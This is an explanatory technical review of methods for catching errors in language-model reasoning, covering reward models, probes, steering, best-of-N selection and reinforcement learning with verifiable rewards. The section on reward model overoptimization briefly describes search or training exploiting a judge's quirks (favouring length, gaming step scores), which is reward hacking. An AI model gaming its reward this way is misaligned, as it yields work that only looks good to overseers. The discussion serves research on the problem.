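# Reducing errors in language-model reasoning by judging finished outputs or intervening during generation

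## How a reasoning trace is produced and where an error can be caught

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a mathematics problem or a programming task, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps before answering. The text of those steps, in one attempt at one problem, is a *reasoning trace*. Working in steps lets a model solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered immediately. But any step can contain an error, and one error can make the later steps that depend on it wrong.

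There are two kinds of methods for reducing these errors. *Outcome-based methods* judge the finished output and use that judgment to pick the best of several attempts or to train the model. *In-generation methods* read the numbers the model computes to produce each word while it is still writing, and may stop the trace, discard it or change those numbers.

### From tokens to a trace

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, and the new token joins the text. Then the computation runs again on a text that is one token longer. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with each token conditional on everything before it. For a text of just three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that gives

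$$P(abc) = P(a)\cdot P(b\mid a)\cdot P(c\mid ab).$$

Because sampling is random, two attempts at the same problem can produce different traces, and one may succeed while the other fails. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation, starting either from the problem alone or from partway through a trace.

Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a long vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, transforms the vector at the current token. With $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what the two blocks add at layer $\ell$,

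$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the *hidden state* at that layer for that token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities. A 40-layer model computes 40,000 hidden states for 1,000 tokens of text, and none of them appear in that text. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the displayed reasoning is itself generated text and need not be a transcript of the hidden computation.

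A model that generates text this way cannot erase what it has written. If it writes "35" where it should have written "30", the 35 stays in the text, and attention can draw on it for every later token. A later step that needs the number will probably copy it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the simplest case, where every step is independently right with the same probability $p$ and the model never corrects itself. The chance of getting through $t$ steps without a mistake is then $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, a trace of 100 steps has no mistakes only about 37% of the time. The formula also makes small improvements in accuracy look valuable, because the length at which the chance of success drops to one half rises from about 69 steps at 99% to about 693 at 99.9%.

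Neither assumption holds for real traces. Mistakes already in the context can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and models trained to think at length largely avoided it in their tests. Models also correct themselves. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish three outcomes after a wrong step. The model may follow it to a wrong answer, flag the error in writing ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7") and recover, or continue with the right value without mentioning the error. The third outcome is possible because the original problem is still in the context and the model can work from that instead. A wrong line in a trace is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the answer will be wrong.

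### Three meanings of "error"

People use the word "error" for at least three different things, which can occur at three different places in one trace. In an invented problem, pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5 dollars. A customer buys four pens and six notebooks, pays with a 50-dollar note, and should get 8 dollars in change. Suppose a model writes the trace below, and someone restarts the model ten times from the end of each step and counts how many of the ten rollouts reach 8.

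| Step | Text | Valid in itself? | Rollouts that reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (the problem alone) | | 9 of 10 |
| 1 | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | Six notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 35. | No | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | Together that makes 12 + 35 = 47. | Debatable | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | Both purchases are in the total, so only the subtraction is left. | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 50 − 47 = 3. | Debatable | 0 of 10 |
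| Answer | 3 dollars | | |

The *final answer*, 3, is wrong. Anyone who has the reference answer can establish that without reading the trace, so the check takes little work. But the final answer alone doesn't show where the reasoning first went wrong.

Step 2 is *invalid in itself*, since six times five is 30. Validity covers more than arithmetic, and *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also counts unwarranted deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions as errors. Correctness is harder to define after the first mistake. Step 3 correctly adds 12 and 35 to get 47, but 47 is the wrong total for the shopping because step 2 was wrong. *ProcessBench* avoids this problem by having annotators mark only the earliest error. The location of that error still depends on how the text is divided into steps, usually at blank lines. A coarser division would combine steps 1 and 2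 and mark both as wrong.

Step 4 is the one *after which no continuation is likely to succeed*. Before it, the model sometimes went back to check the multiplication, first in four of ten rollouts and then in three. Once step 4 declares that only the subtraction remains, none of the ten rollouts goes back. Step 4 contains no false statement, so a judge who reads it for mistakes will pass it, and only the rollouts reveal the problem. Rollouts take a lot of compute, and ten is a small sample. If the true chance of success were one in four, all ten would still fail about once in eighteen tries. Any working definition of an unrecoverable step therefore needs a threshold for "unlikely" and enough rollouts to estimate the chance of success reliably.

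*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes judging whether the current step is correct from predicting whether the solution will succeed. These judgments can differ because a model can recover from an invalid step or fail after a valid one. The final answer is also an unreliable guide to whether the steps are correct. If the trace had ended with "50 − 47 = 8", the second error would have cancelled the first and the answer would have been right. The annotators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) therefore judged the answer and the location of any error separately, which allows all four combinations, including a wrong answer with no clearly identifiable faulty step.

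Which meaning matters depends on the goal. A user who sees only the answer cares whether it is correct. Someone who wants to repair the trace needs to find step 2, because correcting the subtraction at the end would leave the false total in place. Someone who wants to save computing time needs to find step 4, where continuing becomes pointless. The top row of the table matters to all of them. It shows that the model solves this problem nine times in ten, so a fresh attempt is a good remedy. If the top row had shown zero, no later step could have lowered the chance of success, and sampling again would rarely help.

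### Two questions that sort the methods

A method can read the final answer, the text of the steps, or the hidden states. It can then choose among finished outputs, change the model's *weights* (the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model generates text), stop the trace, or alter the hidden states to change the next tokens.

A *majority vote* samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Best-of-N* samples N solutions and returns the one that a judge scores highest. The judge is often an *outcome reward model*, which scores a complete solution, or a *process reward model*, which scores each written step. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains a model on a reward from a fixed check, such as a match with a known answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states, and *steering*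 means changing those states during generation.

| Method | What it reads | What it does with the reading | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers | Chooses an output | Outcome-based |
| Best-of-N with an outcome reward model | Complete solutions | Chooses an output | Outcome-based |
| RLVR | A checkable result, such as the final answer | Changes the weights | Outcome-based |
| Process reward model on finished solutions | Text of the steps | Chooses an output or changes the weights | Outcome-based |
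| Probe with a stopping rule | Hidden states | Stops or discards the trace | In-generation |
| Steering | Hidden states, sometimes only in advance | Alters the hidden states | In-generation |
| Probe score as a training reward | Hidden states | Changes the weights | Mixed |

Mixed forms are common, because any reading can in principle guide any action. For example, a process reward model can score a partial trace and stop it, which intervenes during generation without reading or changing the generator's hidden states. In steering with a fixed vector, researchers take the reading beforehand, when they compute the vector, and the method may then add it during generation without taking another reading.

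Who can use a method depends on what information it requires. A majority vote requires only the final answers, so any customer of a commercial model can run one. A process reward model requires the reasoning steps, but a provider may disclose the full trace, a summary or neither. Methods that read hidden states require access to the running model, so in practice they can be used only by the provider or on models with public weights.

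### Reading a hidden state and changing it

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

To train a probe, researchers collect hidden states with known labels, for instance from traces that ended in right and wrong answers, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ fits the labels. They leave the language model unchanged. For example, a toy hidden state might have two numbers, $h=(2,1)$, and the probe might have $w=(1,-0.5)$ and $b=-0.5$. The sum is $2-0.5-0.5=1$, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the probe's estimated chance of a correct answer is 73%. The labels determine what this probability means. A probe trained on whether final answers were right estimates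 the chance of a right final answer, and it may be of little help in identifying which step is invalid.

Steering goes the other way and writes to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the *steering vector*, a fixed direction, and $\alpha$ is a number that sets how hard to push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, compute $v$ in a common way, by taking the average hidden state from examples that show a behavior and subtracting the average from examples that do not. The model then continues computing from $h'$ instead of $h$, with its weights unchanged. A value of $\alpha$ that works on one input can be wrong for another.

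In the toy example, $v=(1,-1)$ and $\alpha=0.5$ turn $h$ into $(2.5,\,0.5)$, and the probe's estimate rises from 73% to 85% because the push moved the vector in a direction that the probe scores highly. The model's reasoning may not have improved, since a probe can pick up information in a hidden state that the model does not use. The only way to tell whether the model now multiplies six by five correctly is to check the text it goes on to write.

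The individual numbers in a hidden state are rarely interpretable on their own. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that converts the hidden state into a form that is easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the vector into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are trained to be zero for any given token. Its decoder is trained to rebuild the original vector from the few that remain. In good cases, a feature is active when one recognizable concept is present, so a person can inspect it, and its column in the decoder can be used as a steering vector.

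A *transcoder* has almost the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks from the block's input, again through a long list of mostly inactive features. It can therefore stand in for that part of the computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. By replacing the blocks with transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues can trace how a feature in an early layer contributes to one in a later layer. Both tools are approximations, so an analysis that uses them misses whatever they fail to reconstruct.

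### How good is a score?

Probes and reward models both produce scores, which are usually evaluated with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong trace in which the correct trace scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe scores five finished traces for correctness. The three correct traces get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The correct trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

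AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a rule that accepts every trace above 0.5 would then accept none of them. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare errors are, but the share of alarms that are false does. If one step in a hundred is invalid, a probe that catches 90% of invalid steps and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones will raise about eleven false alarms for every correct one. A method that stops the trace at each alarm would then mostly stop sound reasoning.

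## Reward models that choose among finished solutions

Choosing among several finished attempts at one problem tolerates more scoring errors than deciding when to stop a trace, because the judge only has to rank the attempts and doesn't need a threshold. It succeeds whenever it ranks a correct attempt first.

### A verifier for school arithmetic

In 2021 a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) on grade-school word problems still got most of them wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model to recognize correct solutions. They called it a *verifier*, and in current terms it is an outcome reward model. Their test bed was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The procedure was:

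1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the *generator*, on the 7,500 training problems. Stop after two passes, because with more training its solutions become too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference.
3. Train the verifier to predict that label from the text of the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest verifier score.

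The second step produces about 750,000 labels without anyone reading the solutions. Some of the labels are misleading, since a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning is also labeled correct.

The verifier makes a prediction after every token. Cobbe and colleagues compared this with making a single prediction at the end of the solution, and found that predicting at every token was harder to learn but eventually worked better. They suspected that the per-token predictions push the verifier to assess the reasoning throughout, whereas a verifier that makes only one prediction per solution can more easily memorize the right answers to the training problems.

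A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain to a roughly 30-fold increase in model size. But writing 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter model takes about three times as much computation as writing one with the larger model, and the verifier still has to read all 100. In its summary, OpenAI reported that the best system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%.

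Two results cast doubt on how much the verifier checked the solutions. A large generator with a small verifier worked much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Accuracy also rose only until there were about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. Since a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, the verifier must have been choosing worse from it. They explained that a long enough search turns up incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions helped, using the top three to five out of 100 or about the top 30 out of 3,200.

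### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a generator writes $N$ solutions to one problem. Solution $i$ ends in the answer $a_i$, and a reward model gives it the score $r_i$. Best-of-N returns the answer of the solution with the highest score:

$$\hat a_{\text{best}} = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i r_i .$$

A majority vote ignores the scores and counts answers. The bracket below is 1 if solution $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise:

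$$\hat a_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} [a_i = a].$$

A score-weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer:

$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,[a_i = a].$$

Two invented problems show how the rules can give different results. In the first, the price of an 80-dollar jacket falls by 25% and then rises by 25%, and the question is what the jacket costs now. The answer is 75 dollars, because the increase applies to the reduced price of 60 dollars. In the second, a straight fence is 30 meters long with a post every 3 meters, including both ends, and the question is how many posts it has. The answer is 11. A generator writes eight solutions to each problem.

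| Problem | Answer | Solutions | Verifier scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket | 75 (correct) | 2 | 0.90, 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Jacket | 80 | 5 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Jacket | 70 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fence | 11 (correct) | 5 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 3.10 |
| Fence | 10 | 2 | 0.95, 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Fence | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Five of the jacket solutions assume that the two changes cancel, so the majority vote returns 80. The verifier gives those solutions low scores, and best-of-8 returns the correct answer, 75, which only two solutions reached. On the fence problem, the majority vote is correct, but best-of-8 selects a neatly presented solution that divides 30 by 3 and confirms that 10 × 3 = 30. The arithmetic is correct, but the verifier does not detect that the solution counts the ten gaps instead of the eleven posts.

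The score-weighted vote gets both right here, but it can also fail. If the verifier had given each of the five wrong jacket solutions a score of 0.35, their total of 1.75 would have exceeded the correct answer's 1.60.

### Scoring each step

An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tested whether labels on individual steps would train a better judge. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model computes $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$, the probability that solution $x$ to question $q$ has the right final answer. For each step $x_t$, a process reward model computes $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, the probability that the step is correct given the question and the steps before it.

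Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake in each solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. To get more information from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because each contained a mistake the model had failed to detect. In a smaller simulation, this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

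Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, which here is the product of the step probabilities, $\prod_t p_t$. This is the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. The product favors short solutions. At 0.98 per step, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55.

With GPT-4 as the base for the generator and both judges, the percentages of problems solved were:

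| Test | Solutions per problem | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 1,860 | 72.4 | 78.2 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 100 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 100 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 100 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10/12 | 100 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |

The process reward model did best on every test, and on MATH its lead grew with the number of solutions. The outcome reward model did worse than a plain majority vote on all three AP exams (American exams for advanced high-school students), although each exam had at most 60 questions. Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable further gain from weighting the vote by the process reward model's scores.

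The comparison was confounded because the two judges learned from different solutions, and the outcome reward model had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with small models, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. They trained three judges on the same solutions. One learned from step labels, one from whether the large model rated the whole solution sound, and one from whether the final answer matched the reference answer. The judge trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Of the two judges with one label per solution, the one trained on the large model's ratings did better, because right answers that rested on wrong reasoning were not rated sound. So part of the weakness of outcome reward models came from bad labels, and part from having only one label per solution.

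A process reward model can also guide generation before a solution is finished. At each step, the generator produces several continuations, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best one. Beam search is a variant that keeps several partial solutions at a time. Either way, the reward model reads only text, so unlike a probe, it can't use anything the generator computed but didn't write down.

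### Why hard selection finds the judge's mistakes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a search optimizes harder against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. The gold model compared pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

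They expressed the amount of selection as a KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from that of ordinary ones. For best-of-$n$ it has an exact formula (with natural logarithms):

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

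Here $\alpha$ describes how fast selection helps at first and $\beta$ how fast the benefit wears off. The curve rises to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score is 1.18 at 100 samples, peaks at 1.25 near 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

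Random error in the judge explains only some of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a response with proxy score $s$ is then

$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. A higher score still predicts a better response, so more selection never hurts. More selection can lower quality only if the judge systematically overrates the responses it scores highest. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search over many responses will then find answers far longer than any in that data.

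The same logic applies to the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. If higher-scoring solutions were always at least as likely to be correct, extra samples could not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell after 400 samples, so on some problems the solutions with the very highest scores were less likely to be correct than those scored just below them. This also explains why a vote among the top 30 helped, since a wrong solution that happened to score highest had only one vote.

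Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the decline, while a larger generator barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning against the proxies produced a similar rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reviews later work that found the same inverted U in training methods without a separate reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that step scores can be exploited too, since a model trained directly on them can learn the quirks of the process reward model without reasoning any better.

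### Selection in 2026

Newer reward models still add several points to the accuracy of small and mid-sized open models. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a range of reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and averaged the best-of-N results over five values of N from 8 to 128. The table gives some of their results, in percent. Its last column is for a single generator, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which produces long reasoning traces.

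| Reward model | Labels it learned from | Average of six generators | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Supervised PRM | Steps | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Steps, on a much larger scale | 74.1 | 61.0 |
| OVM | Final answers | 73.9 | 62.4 |
| RSP | Steps and final answers | 74.4 | 63.3 |

OVM, which learned only from final answers, nearly matches the best process reward models on this test, so the clear advantage that Lightman and colleagues found for step labels does not appear here. With the DeepSeek generator, using the plain step-trained model to choose among solutions even gave worse results than taking a single attempt.

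RSP, the method that Gan and colleagues propose, addresses a likely reason. Their reward model allows for recovery from a mistake. For each step it estimates a probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t .$$

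If $\beta_t$ is always zero, this reduces to a product of step probabilities like the one in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and a trace's score can never recover after a mistake. With repair, a step that corrects an earlier mistake, with $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and $\beta_t = 0.8$, raises a trace from $p = 0.2$ to 0.83. Removing repair lowered performance by 0.8 points in best-of-N and 3.3 points in beam search.

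When Gan and colleagues trained RSP on final answers alone, best-of-N accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but the score on ProcessBench, which tests finding the earliest error, fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Labels for final answers are therefore enough to pick a solution but much less adequate for locating a mistake. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a possible remedy. Its verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and training rewards it only for correct verdicts on the outcome. Checking the steps makes a correct verdict more likely, so the training also strengthens step checking.

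Guiding the search step by step is riskier than choosing at the end. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had generators propose five versions of each step and kept the one that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored highest. Ordinary mathematical models improved by up to about 70% relative to their unguided accuracy, but three models trained to reason at length gained nothing, and accuracy dropped by as much as 14%. Yet when Gan and colleagues used the same reward model on finished solutions, it raised the DeepSeek generator's accuracy from 51.6% to 61.0%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the generators and benchmarks differ. A plausible explanation for the difference is that long traces include false starts and second thoughts, and keeping only the highest-scoring next step may cut them off before they become useful.

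Dontsov and colleagues blame the reward model's reliance on style. They trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden states and found 50 features that were much more active on traces from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, and only 10 to mathematical content. This shows that the hidden states encode the unfamiliar formatting. It is weaker evidence that formatting strongly affects the scores, because a feature can distinguish two kinds of text without having much effect on the reward.

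Another approach gives a general-purpose language model a checklist of errors. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) had a model study failed traces in one field and compile about 250 error patterns, each with a keyword and instructions for recognizing it. The judge picks the keywords that fit a new trace, checks the patterns under them, and marks the trace wrong if any applies. It caught more wrong traces than a judge without a list in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering. It also marked more correct traces as wrong, and its overall accuracy improved less than its detection of wrong traces. When used as a training reward for a small model on competition mathematics, the checklist judge led to 15.2% accuracy, against 10.5% with the plain judge and 16.1% with a check against known answers. The difference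 between the checklist judge and the known-answer check is about three of the 340 validation problems.

Majority voting is an alternative to all of these judges and needs no training. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied that question using 150 recent competition problems and three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 solutions was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%. Even a perfect judge could therefore have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes, because in the rest none of the 16 solutions had the correct answer.

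Overriding the vote helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. With $R$ wrong answers made right, $D$ right answers made wrong and $N$ cases, accuracy changes by $(R-D)/N$. Ma and Zhang generated eight new attempts per problem and replaced the vote when enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the attempts were further reasoning by the same model, they rarely changed the vote. Programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran did better. When at least six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 votes per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Judges that chose among existing answers had mixed results. Having the same model check the leading answers under a strict rule raised accuracy by 0.1 points. A larger model that chose among five candidates raised it by 4.9 points on one set of problems and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

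Help from a stronger model produced the largest gain, 14 points for the weakest of the three. But the combination was no better than a vote among the stronger model's own solutions, even when limited to the eight it had already written to help. Ma and Zhang conclude that it makes more sense for anyone with access to both models to try the stronger one alone before building a system to correct the weaker one.

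## Training with verifiable rewards

Choosing among finished solutions does not change the model that generates them, so every new problem requires many attempts and a judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) updates the model's weights based on whether its solutions pass a fixed check, so that a single attempt at a later problem is more likely to be right. The check is a program that compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or runs the code against a set of tests in programming.

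The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, by trial and error to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following a required format that separates the reasoning from the answer.

### One update, step by step

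The training algorithm is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and the check gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which says how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} .$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them reach the right answer. Leaving the format reward aside, the two right attempts get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

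$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(1-0.25)^2 + 6\,(0-0.25)^2}{8}} = 0.433 .$$

The advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} = +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} = -0.58 .$$

Next, the algorithm changes the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The probability of an attempt is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. In simplified form, with $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ computes, $q$ for the problem and $o_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of attempt $i$, the update follows the direction

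$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}) .$$

Every token in a correct attempt gets +1.73, and every token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. In a correct attempt, the decisive idea therefore gets the same credit as the filler words and any false steps.

Two restraints limit how much each update changes the model. The first limits how much the probability of an attempt can change relative to the model that generated it. With a limit of 20%, for example, the update stops raising the probability of a correct attempt once it is 1.2 times as likely. DeepSeek found that a tight limit hurt performance and a loose one could make training unstable. The second is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this reference copy every 400 steps.

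An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which removes the need for that network but makes the signal depend on a mix of successes and failures. If only one of the eight attempts is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. The same happens if all eight succeed. In both cases the standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

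This matters most for hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Sixteen attempts, the number DeepSeek used per problem, will all fail 85% of the time.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem. Its main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a majority vote across attempts brought accuracy to 86.7%. The traces grew much longer and the model rechecked its work more often, although the reward did not depend directly on length or checking.

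R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages, combining fine-tuning on readable examples with more reinforcement learning. An early version dropped to 59.0% on AIME, and the finished model reached 79.8%. Most of the later improvement was in following instructions and giving answers that people prefer, so the mathematical ability came largely from training against the fixed check.

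Those results date from January 2025, and by 2026 RLVR had become a standard part of training reasoning models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, and its examples of usable checks include answers, tests, valid proofs and simulator scores. GRPO has many later variants, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) credits two of them, DAPO and GSPO, with making training more efficient and stable. A recurring problem is *entropy collapse*, which *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes as a model becoming overconfident early in training and exploring too little afterward.

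### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems that it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They compared trained models with their *base models*, meaning the same models before RLVR, and gave both many attempts. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance is

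$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves when allowed many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 80% and lowers B to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 11% to 40%, but the model can no longer solve B, however many attempts it gets.

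| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@9 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 52% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved, and it also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. The choice of algorithm made little difference, as all six they tried left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

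Training on the written traces of a stronger model can extend what a model is able to solve. A model trained this way beat its base model at every number of attempts. The traces contain solutions that the weaker model might never have produced, whereas RLVR can reward only what the model itself writes.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky answers. On AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times per attempt,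 and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

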